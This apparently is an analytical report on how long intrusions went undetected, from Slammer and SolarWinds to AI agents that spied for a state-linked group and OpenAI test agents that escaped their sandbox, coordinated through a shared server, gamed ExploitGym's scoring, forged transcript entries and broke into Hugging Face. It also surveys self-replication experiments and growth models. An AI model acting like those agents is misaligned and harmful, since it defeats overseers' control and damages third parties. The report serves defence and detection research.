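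Slammer was impossible to miss because its traffic cut off whole sites, disrupted cash machines and led to cancelled flights. *The minutes seem like hours* (Donelan, 2003) reconstructed the reports on NANOG, a mailing list for network operators. The first came 13 minutes after the outbreak began and reported problems at Level 3, a large internet carrier. Like the people who first saw the Morris worm, the sender didn't name the cause. The first message to mention port 1434, the numbered channel that Slammer attacked, came at 1:28am, 58 minutes after the outbreak began, though some people had discussed it earlier on private lists.

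The security company Symantec later said it had warned paying customers roughly half an hour before anyone else detected the worm. Donelan had not seen that warning and had found no reports from before 12:25am. He suspected that some of the firewall records showing earlier times came from computers with wrong clocks.

Within an hour, many sites were blocking traffic to port 1434. Weaver and colleagues wrote that a substantial response began later, after two to three hours. By either account, Slammer had already infected almost every vulnerable computer, so the response relieved the congestion but did not limit the spread. The researchers estimated that defenders had between 30 seconds and one minute to act.

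Slammer's noise still made it much easier to find. Moore and colleagues thought that if the worm had stopped spreading after ten minutes, people would probably have needed hours or days to identify the attack, and might never have found many of the infected computers. Noise therefore helps people discover malware sooner, but early recognition prevents infections only if defenders can act faster than the malware spreads. The Morris worm spread over a night, which gave some sites time to protect themselves, but Slammer spread too quickly for that.

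Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against fast worms had to be automatic. False alarms are a serious problem for such defences, because nobody checks them before the system acts. A system that blocked everything the detector in the worked example flagged would block about 1,000 harmless events for every hostile one. Slammer was unusually easy to block, since few important services used its port. If a worm had spread through the port for ordinary web traffic, blocking that port could have done more damage than the worm.

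### Were the discoveries luck?

People attribute the discovery of the XZ backdoor to luck more often than any other discovery. Schneier (2024) wrote in *XZ Utils Backdoor* that the security world "got really lucky", because an engineer, Andres Freund, found the backdoor almost by accident, weeks before it would have become part of Debian and Red Hat Linux. Freund himself spoke of coincidences. The computer company Oxide (2024), introducing a podcast episode with Freund, instead credited his habit of digging into details.

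Freund was lucky to be measuring performance on an older computer that ran an early version of the backdoored software. But finding the backdoor also took persistence and skill, since many engineers in his position would have ignored half a second of processor time on a failed login.

If Freund had missed the backdoor, it would have reached far more computers, giving more people a chance to find it. So luck may explain why it was found so early better than why it was found at all. But a later discovery was not certain, because Jia Tan had already removed the cause of the Valgrind errors and might have made the backdoor faster too, which would have made other engineers less likely to notice it.

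Luck played a smaller part in most of the other cases. FireEye found the SolarWinds backdoor through a month-long investigation, and Symantec found Stuxnet 0.5 through a deliberate search. Ulasen's case depended more on chance, because he learned of the crashes through a friend.

Persistence alone was not enough either. Behrooz correctly suspected a virus at Neda almost a year before Ulasen's discovery but made no progress. Guerrero-Saade spent months on fast16 before giving up for several years. Many other engineers must have spent days investigating a slow login and found an ordinary bug. Nobody keeps a record of those investigations, so the recorded cases cannot show how often following up a small anomaly uncovers an attack.

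## Two intrusions carried out by AI agents, and how they were noticed

In the cases described so far, people either directed the intrusion or wrote a program that followed fixed instructions. But in at least two recent intrusions, AI agents carried out most of the steps. An AI agent is an AI model that works through a task by running commands and reacting to the results. In 2025, agents using Claude, a model from the US company Anthropic, spied for a group that Anthropic links to the Chinese state. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, although nobody had told them to.

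Anthropic discovered the first intrusion itself. Hugging Face discovered the second while it was going on, a week before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. But OpenAI's staff had seen agents breaking the rules since about 26 May.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic's staff noticed that someone was using Claude to attack many organisations at once. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), people chose the targets, and Claude searched the targets' networks for weaknesses, wrote and ran the attacks, and sorted the stolen data. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work of carrying out the attacks.

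The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

Anthropic says "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection, but doesn't say which alert or measurement revealed it. At the attack's peak, Claude carried out several operations per second. Anthropic cites this speed as evidence that an AI was doing the work, so the speed may not have been what triggered detection.

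The investigation took ten days. During that time, Anthropic banned the accounts it identified, notified affected organisations and contacted the authorities. It published its report in November, about two months after the discovery.

The discovery lag is unknown because Anthropic gives no start date. It says only that the operators went unnoticed long enough to launch their campaign, which could mean days or months. It also doesn't say whether any victim noticed the intrusion before Anthropic did. Anthropic notified some organisations, which suggests that those organisations didn't know, but another victim could have found the intruders without telling Anthropic.

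Anthropic could see activity against all of the targets, while each victim could see only its own network. But Anthropic could not see anything the group did without Claude. It found evidence that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer operations, so some intrusions may have continued after Anthropic banned the accounts.

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the break-in

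OpenAI trains and tests agents in environments that are supposed to isolate them from one another and, for many tasks, from the internet. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages. Many agents shared one copy of it, and some began leaving notes for each other there.

The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 gives dates for the main events.

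| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since 8 May |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | An agent tries to attack Artifactory to reach the internet | 0 |
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 4 |
| About 26 May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | 18 |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator access to Artifactory | 49 |
| 27 June | A security alert leads OpenAI's responders to the message board | 50 |
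| 5 July | After an outage, responders discover the administrator access | 58 |
| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 64 |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts them out | 66 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in | 69 |
| 19 July | OpenAI receives another alert and begins stopping the tests | 72 |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents with the break-in | 73 |

The agents probably first acted outside their task on 8 May, when one tried to attack Artifactory to get internet access and failed. OpenAI had unintentionally given it a task that depended on online documents it could not open. An agent had also written a file to Artifactory on 20 April, but OpenAI doesn't explain what the file was for, and it may have been harmless. Counting from 20 April instead would add 18 days to every figure in the table.

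A team first noticed the message board around 26 May. OpenAI does not name the team, give the exact day or say what the team did about it.

On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to agents in ExploitGym, a test of whether an AI model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. They also found that the agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. OpenAI doesn't say why. One possible reason is that agents in ExploitGym are supposed to attack software, so signs of an attack were less surprising there than elsewhere.

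Heavy traffic from the agents made Artifactory unavailable late on 4 July, much as the Morris worm had overloaded the computers it infected. The next day responders found an unauthorised administrator account and software that let the agents run commands. They took Artifactory offline, installed a fresh copy, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported it to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. At 00:06 UTC, agents reached the internet again through a different flaw.

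OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not yet know about the message board or understand its significance, even though responders had found it eight days earlier.

Unlike most people who saw early signs in the older cases, OpenAI's responders identified the right cause on 27 June. But they underestimated how serious it was, as SolarWinds' staff had when two customers complained.

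The date of recognition is therefore hard to pin down. The responders knew on 27 June that agents were misusing the network. By 5 July they had also found that agents had taken over a system, so 5 July, 58 days after the first known attempt, is the safer choice. OpenAI did not begin shutting down ExploitGym until 19 July.

Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit's lawsuit accuses OpenAI of knowing that hundreds of agents were out of control. California sued separately on 16 November, alleging that OpenAI had endangered the public, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the case targets a problem every major AI lab faces. The company's own dates show that some employees knew before the break-in that agents were breaking the rules, but not that anyone expected an attack on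 another company.

### Two and a half days inside Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found working login credentials for 14 Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the message board. At 4:38am UTC on Saturday 11 July, agents got a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data. By 4:07pm they were running their own commands on the company's systems. They eventually ran commands on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private collections of source code.

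Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions. They ran from 2:28am UTC on 9 July to 2:14pm on 13 July, according to an extract in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. The daily figures in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* show that 7,677 of the actions took place on 11 July. About 4,900 came on the two days before the agents got into Hugging Face's servers, so Hugging Face had little chance of seeing them at the time.

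Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says an AI model sorted the company's security alerts, and several signals together revealed the break-in. It does not give the time of the first signal. The statement appeared on Thursday 16 July and dates the detection to "earlier this week", which probably means Monday 13 July, the day Hugging Face cut off the agents' access. The company also says serious alerts will now reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that a weekend alert may have gone unanswered for a while.

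The break-in therefore went undiscovered for at most about 58 hours. Agents in an unrelated training run had already misused Hugging Face accounts on 26 May, when they used publicly exposed credentials to create files and small web applications on the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected with the July attack, and neither company says that Hugging Face noticed it at the time.

Hugging Face worked out that an AI system was attacking it, but could not tell which model the system used or who was running it. The company used AI agents to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job it says would usually take days. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked its requests because they contained real attack commands, so it switched to a model it could run on its own computers. It published its full technical timeline on 27 July, two weeks after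 the break-in ended.

The attack began to shrink before Hugging Face shut the agents out. At about 1:30am UTC on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices with a researcher from another organisation, Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that some outside process probably stopped the agents, but METR could not find out what it was.

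### How OpenAI connected the two incidents

On 17 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents had carried out the attack. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this enquiry to 16 July, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference.

At 12:03pm UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's monitoring tool reported unusual requests from accounts connected with Artifactory. Agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. About five and a half hours later, responders began stopping ExploitGym runs.

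The next day, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them because its intruder had stolen them, and had found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server in its own evidence. This gave OpenAI good reason to think, nine days after the break-in began, that both companies were investigating the same agents.

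The alert of 19 July came from an attack that was not part of the Hugging Face break-in. If the agents had done nothing suspicious after 13 July, OpenAI might not have learned of its own involvement until Hugging Face followed up on the server name.

Early accounts of the discovery seemed to conflict. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* repeated a Reuters report that OpenAI did not know what had happened until after the attack was over. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The later dates show that Reuters was right about the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement is accurate for the attack on its own systems, but a reader could easily take it to mean that OpenAI had also noticed the attack on Hugging Face.

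OpenAI also says that the monitoring it has since introduced, which examines the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. This is plausible, because the agents often discussed what they were doing openly in that reasoning. But the company made this estimate when it already knew what to look for. An alert would also have helped only if someone had stopped the test, and no one had done so after the alert of 27 June.

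### How long it took to learn the scale

In its first statement, OpenAI named the models involved but did not mention a message board or say how many agents had taken part. It first disclosed the message board at Black Hat on 5 August, according to Fortune (2026).

The investigators from METR and Redwood visited OpenAI three times. They learned how many agents there were only on the last visit, when they had nearly all the transcripts, which recorded each agent's actions and reasoning.

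| Visit | Transcripts available | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 80 at first, then about 285 | No confident conclusions; most of the message board arrived late on the last day |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | A clearer picture of how the agents worked together, but most of the agents' activity was missing |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | About 1,200 agents communicating and 700 joining the attack |

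OpenAI made the connection on 20 July. It took almost four more weeks to learn the scale, and the public learned it on 26 August, 37 days after OpenAI made the connection.

After the second visit, OpenAI checked about 300 messages on the attack and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity. On the third visit, the investigators picked 100 messages at random and traced 99 of them to agents in the larger set. They concluded that those agents had produced well over 95% of the traffic on the main message board, which came to more than 70,000 messages and files.

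The figure of 1,200 covers only agents that used the main board between 8 and 13 July, and leaves out those that had used earlier boards in May and June. METR saw only one transcript from before Artifactory was rebuilt on 6 July, so the account of those earlier weeks comes almost entirely from OpenAI.

The figure of 700 is an estimate by GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that the investigators used to sort the transcripts. The same model powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and an unreleased research model powered nearly all the rest. The investigators found several mistakes in the analysis and could not rule out that the model had misled them. But they had little choice but to use a model, because many transcripts were millions of words or word fragments long.

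METR also found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how ExploitGym would score them. OpenAI had said in July that they were trying to steal the test's solutions. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and had already worked out the answers another way. They looked for information about the scoring system because they expected it to reject answers obtained that way, although OpenAI had not switched on such a check.

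None of the agents warned a human, though a search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered it.

### Comparison with the older cases

| Case | Start to first notice | Start to recognition | Recognition to understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | 1½ to 5 hours | 3 to 7 hours | Under 2 days |
| Stuxnet 1.x | Probably 30 days | 360 days | 5 months |
| SolarWinds | About 2 months | 262 days | Up to 5 months |
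| Claude espionage campaign | Unknown | Unknown | About 10 days |
| OpenAI's agents, as seen by OpenAI | About 18 days | 58 days | About 6 weeks |
| The break-in, as seen by Hugging Face | At most 58 hours | At most 58 hours | 2 weeks |

The last two rows start from different kinds of events. OpenAI's row starts from the attempt of 8 May, and Hugging Face's from the first disclosure of internal data on 11 July.

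Hugging Face recognised its intruder faster than the victims did in any of the older cases except the Morris worm and Slammer. The agents were easier to notice because they were so active, with more than 12,000 recorded actions in the two and a half days of the break-in. METR also found very little evidence that they tried to hide from people. When they did try to conceal something, it was mostly from automated checks.

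The two companies also combined their evidence quickly, unlike the Justice Department and Volexity in the SolarWinds case. They made the connection on the day OpenAI found the stolen credentials. They were lucky that OpenAI needed to contact the one company that could recognise the credentials.

Investigators took much longer to understand what the agents had done than the teams at MIT and Berkeley took to understand the Morris worm, although OpenAI had far more information. Every copy of the worm ran the same code, so the teams could understand them all by taking one apart. The agents chose their own actions and divided the work among themselves, so investigators could not learn what the group had done by studying one agent.

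### Records held by the developers

In both incidents, the models ran on computers that their developers controlled, so the developers had records of what the models did. Anthropic could connect attacks on about 30 organisations because they all involved Anthropic accounts. OpenAI had the agents' commands, messages and written reasoning. Hugging Face had much less, and reconstructed the intrusion partly from logs the agents had left on a rented computer elsewhere. An AI system running on computers outside its developer's control would leave the developer no such records.

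OpenAI searched millions of old training and test runs after the break-in and found that unauthorised communication between agents had become more serious during training. Evidence of this had been accumulating in the records for weeks before anyone looked for it.

The records were not completely reliable either. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false entries that agents had created while testing ways to deceive the scoring system. All those investigators found were small and obvious, and METR says it may have missed subtler ones. An earlier search for deception, on the smaller set of transcripts, found none of these false entries.

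## What these delays imply for detecting a rogue AI

A rogue AI could stay hidden for years, as fast16 and the oldest version of Stuxnet did. People might instead find it much sooner, because those programs were small, narrowly aimed or nearly idle, while an AI that keeps copying itself needs computing power, money and network traffic, all of which leave traces.

AI agents have already broken out of test environments and into other organisations' systems, but a full escape is still hypothetical (Sourbut, *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, 2026). The evidence for either prediction therefore comes from older malware and laboratory tests.

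### How the predictions fit the cases

These cases support predicting a very long delay in detection only for an AI that stays small. Fast16 and Stuxnet 0.5 spread very narrowly, and an AI that imitated them would have to give up most of its growth. A single copy that did very little on a forgotten server might go undetected for as long as they did.

The prediction that widely spread malware will be discovered early also has exceptions. Nobody recognised the SolarWinds backdoor for 262 days, although up to 18,000 customers had installed it. The later versions of Stuxnet spread to people with no connection to Natanz but went undiscovered for 360 days.

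OpenAI's agents are the most worrying exception. Their activity overloaded a shared server, but OpenAI did not begin stopping the tests until about two weeks later. Growth leaves evidence, but the people who see it may not understand it or act on it.

A large program that nobody ever found would also be missing from the record, so the link between size and early discovery may look stronger than it is.

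### What carries over from malware

Four causes of delay in the older cases could also hide an AI.

| Cause of delay | Earlier case | How it could delay the discovery of an AI |
|---|---|---|
| People blame a fault | Spafford blamed hardware for the load caused by the Morris worm | The owner of a busy server blames a badly configured job |
| People trust the channel | SolarWinds' customers trusted signed updates | The AI uses a valid account, or rents a server like any other customer |
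| Nobody watches the device | BRICKSTORM ran on appliances | Copies run on office equipment or television boxes |
| Each victim has part of the evidence | The Justice Department and Volexity did not compare notes | A cloud company sees the server, a bank sees the payments and a victim sees the break-in |

The closest human comparison is the North Korean IT workers in Mandiant's cases, who went undetected for a median of 122 days while doing ordinary paid work. An AI that sold its work online could hide in the same way, and its income could pay for its computers.

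The comparison has limits, because thousands of copies of one model would probably produce similar work and need many accounts to receive the money. Job platforms and banks could look for these patterns.

Unlike malware, an AI can also change its behaviour when it suspects someone is looking for it. Human intruders already do this. After their victim had started investigating, the BRICKSTORM operators installed a copy of their malware with a built-in delay of months. But they had to notice the investigation and respond themselves, whereas every copy of an AI could do both without waiting for orders. So if signs of the AI stop soon after a search begins, that is only weak evidence that it has gone.

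Defenders can also use AI, as Hugging Face did to investigate its break-in. AI could check many of the alarms that security staff now dismiss for lack of time. It would make mistakes, as the model that sorted OpenAI's transcripts did, but it is still a large help, and defenders in most of the older cases had no comparable tool.

### Whether AI systems can copy themselves

In 2024 METR described a threat it called rogue replication, in which AI agents acquire resources, copy themselves and evade shutdown. At that time, no model could complete every step.

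The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) then built RepliBench, a set of tests published in 2025 that covers the separate skills an AI would need to replicate itself: obtaining computing power and money, copying out a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), installing the model on a new computer and keeping access to that computer. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success in the institute's self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. AISI had not seen any model try to replicate spontaneously.

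In the third quarter of 2025, the best models were good at getting computing power and money, but struggled to install themselves on new computers and keep access. AISI warns that even a perfect score on the tests would not prove that a model could replicate in the real world, because they are simplified and cover each skill separately.

In a May 2026 test, reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues told an agent to break into a server, find a password, copy a model onto the server and start it running. Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded in 6% of the attempts it did not refuse. Claude Opus 4.6, released nine months later, succeeded in 81%. Neither had access to its own weights, so both copied an open model that anyone can download.

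The open model Qwen3.6-27B copied itself in 33% of the attempts it did not refuse. In a further test, it spread from one rented machine to three others, across three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each new copy attacked the next machine without human intervention.

These tests left out several obstacles. Each server had one easy flaw and no defences, and the researchers told the agent which server to attack. Air and colleagues think the main difficulty outside the laboratory would be finding servers that a model can break into and that have suitable GPUs, the chips that run large models.

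An experiment published the following month used a more realistic network. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes a worm that used an open model to plan a separate attack on each computer. In 15 trials on an isolated network of 33 simulated machines, the worm had copied itself to about 20 of them on average after seven days. It also read public advisories and used them to exploit flaws disclosed after the model's training had ended. Fixing one flaw would stop an ordinary worm that depended on it, but this worm could still spread by exploiting others.

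Only a few machines needed a GPU, because once the worm controlled one, copies on weaker machines could send it their queries. In the main experiment, the researchers ran the model on a shared pool of GPUs to save hardware, so the worm didn't have to install it. When they tested this step separately, the worm installed a working copy of the model in 69% of attempts. But every machine had at least one known weakness, and none ran antivirus software, so the worm would probably have spread more slowly in a real company.

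The hardware requirement may soon fall much further. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reports experiments at Anthropic with cheap internet-connected devices. A small model with 9 billion weights got a model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Small models could do many of the steps of replication separately but made mistakes when combining them. GLM-5.2, a stronger open model, completed the whole sequence in simplified tests. If small models keep improving at the same rate, Zhou and Freeman expect them to match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026.

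Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that the researchers removed some security steps from the tests. According to The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026), critics also object that the experiments do not show self-replication because the model in control ran elsewhere. If copies depend on a model elsewhere, defenders can detect them by their connections to it and stop them all by switching it off. The experiments are better evidence that cheap devices can run a useful model than that a model could take over those devices unaided.

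### The traces of a growing population

The largest model that Air and colleagues had agents copy was about 119 gigabytes, roughly 300 million times the size of the Slammer worm. Experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* argue that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably look suspicious.

That objection is good for large models and monitored networks but weaker elsewhere. A model with 9 billion weights, stored at four bits each, takes up about 4.5 gigabytes, no more than a long film. A copy can also download an open model from a public website, as some did in the experiments by Air and colleagues, and that traffic looks like any other download.

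A running model also keeps a GPU busy, and scanning for new victims leaves records in network logs. Air and colleagues write that defenders could look for both signs, but that they could be hard to pick out. The agents used several methods to transfer the model and set up each copy differently, and companies that work with AI move large models and start new ones every day. GPU activity that would be strange on an accountant's server would be normal at one of these companies.

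The worm built by Guan and colleagues was easy to recognise. It called back to its other copies through unusual network ports, added its own login keys to the machines it entered and used the same passwords on many of them. But the researchers deliberately gave it no means of hiding, and they warn that a future worm could use the same reasoning to remove its traces from logs or imitate normal traffic.

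A rogue AI's money may be harder to hide than its network traffic. One copy of Qwen3.6-27B runs on a single A100, a data-centre GPU that rents for $1 to $2 an hour. Running 17 copies continuously would cost about $12,000 to $24,000 a month, and a cloud company might not notice a customer spending that much. Running 8,800 copies would cost $6 million to $13 million a month. The AI would have to earn or steal that much and move it through accounts that banks monitor.

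An AI that stole computing power wouldn't have to pay for it, but the owners could notice. Criminals already do something similar when they secretly mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. The owner of a hijacked GPU loses computing time and pays for the electricity, but may blame a fault or a program a colleague is running.

### How far an AI could grow before anyone noticed

If a population of AI copies doubles at a steady rate, its size at recognition is

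N = N₀ · 2^(L/d)

where N₀ is the number of copies at the start, L is the discovery lag in days and d is the doubling time in days. The table shows how many times larger the population would become for three delays from Mandiant's investigations. They are the median for all intrusions in 2025, the median for espionage and for North Korean workers, and the average for BRICKSTORM.

| Delay | Doubling every 7 days | Every 30 days | Every 90 days |
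|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 122 days | 176,000 | 17 | 2.6 |
| 393 days | 80 million billion | 8,800 | 21 |

These figures are illustrations, not forecasts. The largest far exceeds the number of computers in the world, so growth would have to slow long before reaching it. The delays also come from dwell times in single networks, and a whole population could take more or less time to discover.

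A rogue AI's doubling time matters as much as the delay in detecting it, and nobody knows what the doubling time would be. Zhou and Freeman suggest days for an AI that spreads across cheap devices. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, the worm took about five days to reach half the network. Its growth was roughly linear at first and then slowed as the easy targets ran out. If growth had been exponential, reaching half the network in that time would have meant doubling about every 30 hours.

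Under the formula, shortening the longest delays matters most. With a 30-day doubling time, halving a 393-day delay would reduce the final population from 8,800 times its starting size to 94 times. Halving a 14-day delay would reduce it only from 1.4 times to 1.2 times.

The starting number of agents, N₀, may also be well above one. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. If a group of that size escaped and doubled every 30 days, it would number about 12,000 after 122 days.

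#### When a population grows at all

The formula assumes that the population does grow, but copies can also disappear. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, borrow an equation from ecology that includes these losses:

τ · dN/dt = N(κq − μ)

A rogue AI's attempt to add copies of itself takes an average time τ and succeeds with probability q. Each success adds κ copies on average, and the population loses a fraction μ of its existing copies in time τ. The population grows only if κq is greater than μ, and its doubling time is then τ · ln 2 ÷ (κq − μ).

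Suppose that each copy of a rogue AI spends ten days on an attempt to create another copy and succeeds 33% of the time, while defenders remove 10% of the copies every ten days. The population then doubles about every 30 days, and each copy survives for 100 days on average. If defenders could cut this survival time to less than 30 days, they would remove copies faster than the AI could add them.

The dwell time of each copy affects whether the population of copies grows, while the discovery lag determines how large that population is when someone realises that the separate infections belong together. Defenders could limit an AI's spread without knowing what it was, by removing each copy as ordinary malware.

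Cooperation between copies could change this, because their chance of success may then rise with their number. Suppose ten copies working together succeed in 5% of attempts and a hundred succeed in 15%, with the same losses as before and one new copy per member after each success. The group of ten would shrink, while the group of a hundred would grow. "Critical population size" is Crawley and Tanaka's term for the size at which a group switches from shrinking to growing. The existence of this threshold is a reason to act while a population is small, even if it seems to be dying out.

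Crawley and Tanaka call their model a toy theory and do not use it to predict actual numbers. It assumes that suitable computers never become scarce and that a copy is no more likely to be caught in a large population than in a small one. Both assumptions favour growth, and Crawley and Tanaka suggest relaxing them.

#### Growth as a cause of discovery

More copies give people more chances to recognise the AI. Suppose that each copy has a small, independent chance h of being the one that gives the AI away on any day. If the population starts with one copy and doubles every d days, the probability that nobody has recognised it after L days is

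P = exp[−h · d · (2^(L/d) − 1) ÷ ln 2]

The table assumes a doubling time of 30 days.

| Daily chance per copy | Even chance of recognition by | Copies by then | Same chance for a single copy that never spreads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Day 220 | about 160 | 19 years |
| 1 in 100,000 | Day 319 | about 1,600 | 190 years |

This calculation reconciles the two predictions. A program that never spreads can stay hidden for decades, but one that keeps doubling is likely to be found within a year, even if each copy is just as hard to detect. For a growing population to have an even chance of staying hidden for 393 days, each copy's daily chance of exposing the population would have to be no more than about one in 550,000.

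Better hiding still helps the AI. When each copy becomes ten times harder to recognise, discovery comes only about 100 days later, but by then there are ten times as many copies, so the delay alone is a poor measure of the danger.

As with the victims of SolarWinds, the chances of detecting each copy may not be independent, so a thousand copies on the same kind of unwatched device may be almost as hard to find as one.

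### Measures that the cases support

#### Keeping logs for longer

Keeping logs for longer would have shown more of the BRICKSTORM intrusions. It would matter even more with a self-copying AI, because defenders have to find every copy. If they miss one and the number of copies doubles every 30 days, there will be about 17 after 122 days.

Storing logs is fairly cheap. A company that produces 10 gigabytes of logs a day and pays 2 cents a month per gigabyte would spend $18 a month to keep 90 days of logs and $80 a month to keep 400 days. Searching the logs and protecting the personal data in them would probably cost more than storing them.

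Logs mainly help after someone has recognised a problem, since nobody reads most of them before that. An intruder may also falsify them. Guan and colleagues checked each machine separately rather than rely on their worm's own logs, because the worm could rewrite its code. Companies should therefore send copies of their logs to a system that the monitored machines cannot change.

#### Following up small anomalies

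Freund and FireEye's analyst both made their discoveries by following up a small anomaly, but a company cannot spend days on every anomaly. It can start with a quick check, such as asking a server's owner whether they started the job that is using its GPU.

If the check does not explain the anomaly, staff should record it as unexplained instead of closing it as a false alarm. A searchable list of unexplained cases would make it harder to dismiss a match like the one between the two complaints SolarWinds received, and companies could compare their lists. Keeping a list takes staff time, and sharing it may expose a company to lawsuits or reveal its weaknesses. An AI whose activity looks entirely ordinary, such as one doing paid work, will not appear on the list.

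#### Re-examining old samples

Searches of old files turned up Stuxnet 0.5 and fast16, and AI has since made it much cheaper to analyse what such searches find.

The method may work less well on an AI, because its attacks need not come from a fixed file. The model itself is a fixed file, but finding a public model on a computer proves little, since many people install such models for ordinary reasons.

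For AI systems, the records that developers keep of their agents' actions may be more useful than old files. Developers could search these records regularly rather than wait for an incident, as OpenAI did. They would have to store huge amounts of text, some of it from customers who expect privacy, and would still have no records of what an AI did after it escaped.

#### Watching neglected systems

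The BRICKSTORM and Daxin cases support monitoring machines that nobody has been watching. The first step is a complete list of devices. If a device cannot run security software, its owner can still monitor its traffic from outside. To help detect a rogue AI, the list should include GPU servers, cloud accounts and internal services that many agents share, such as Artifactory at OpenAI.

Organisations can also divide their networks so that a program on one machine can reach only a few others. In the experiment by Guan and colleagues, every machine could reach every other, which they describe as the worst case. Dividing a network takes work and can break connections that people need, but it slows intruders even when no one has noticed them.

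This measure will work poorly for devices in people's homes. Few people will ever check what their television box is running, so the task would fall to manufacturers and internet providers. They could look for unusual traffic from many similar boxes, but they would need a reason to look and the right to inspect the traffic.

#### Deciding who will act

Detection helps only if somebody responds, and OpenAI's test continued after the alert of 27 June. A developer can decide in advance which observations should end a test and who has authority to end it, though this will also end some harmless tests.

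Two AI companies now give self-replication less weight in their safety policies. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic once listed it among the thresholds for stronger safeguards but removed it in 2026. OpenAI moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a model's release.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies work with AISI to monitor developments and respond to cyber threats, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The government also funds research on loss of control. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that laboratories locked down their systems quickly after the summer's break-ins, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept up with what AI can do. OpenAI's delays support that argument, though Hugging Face detected the same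 agents quickly.
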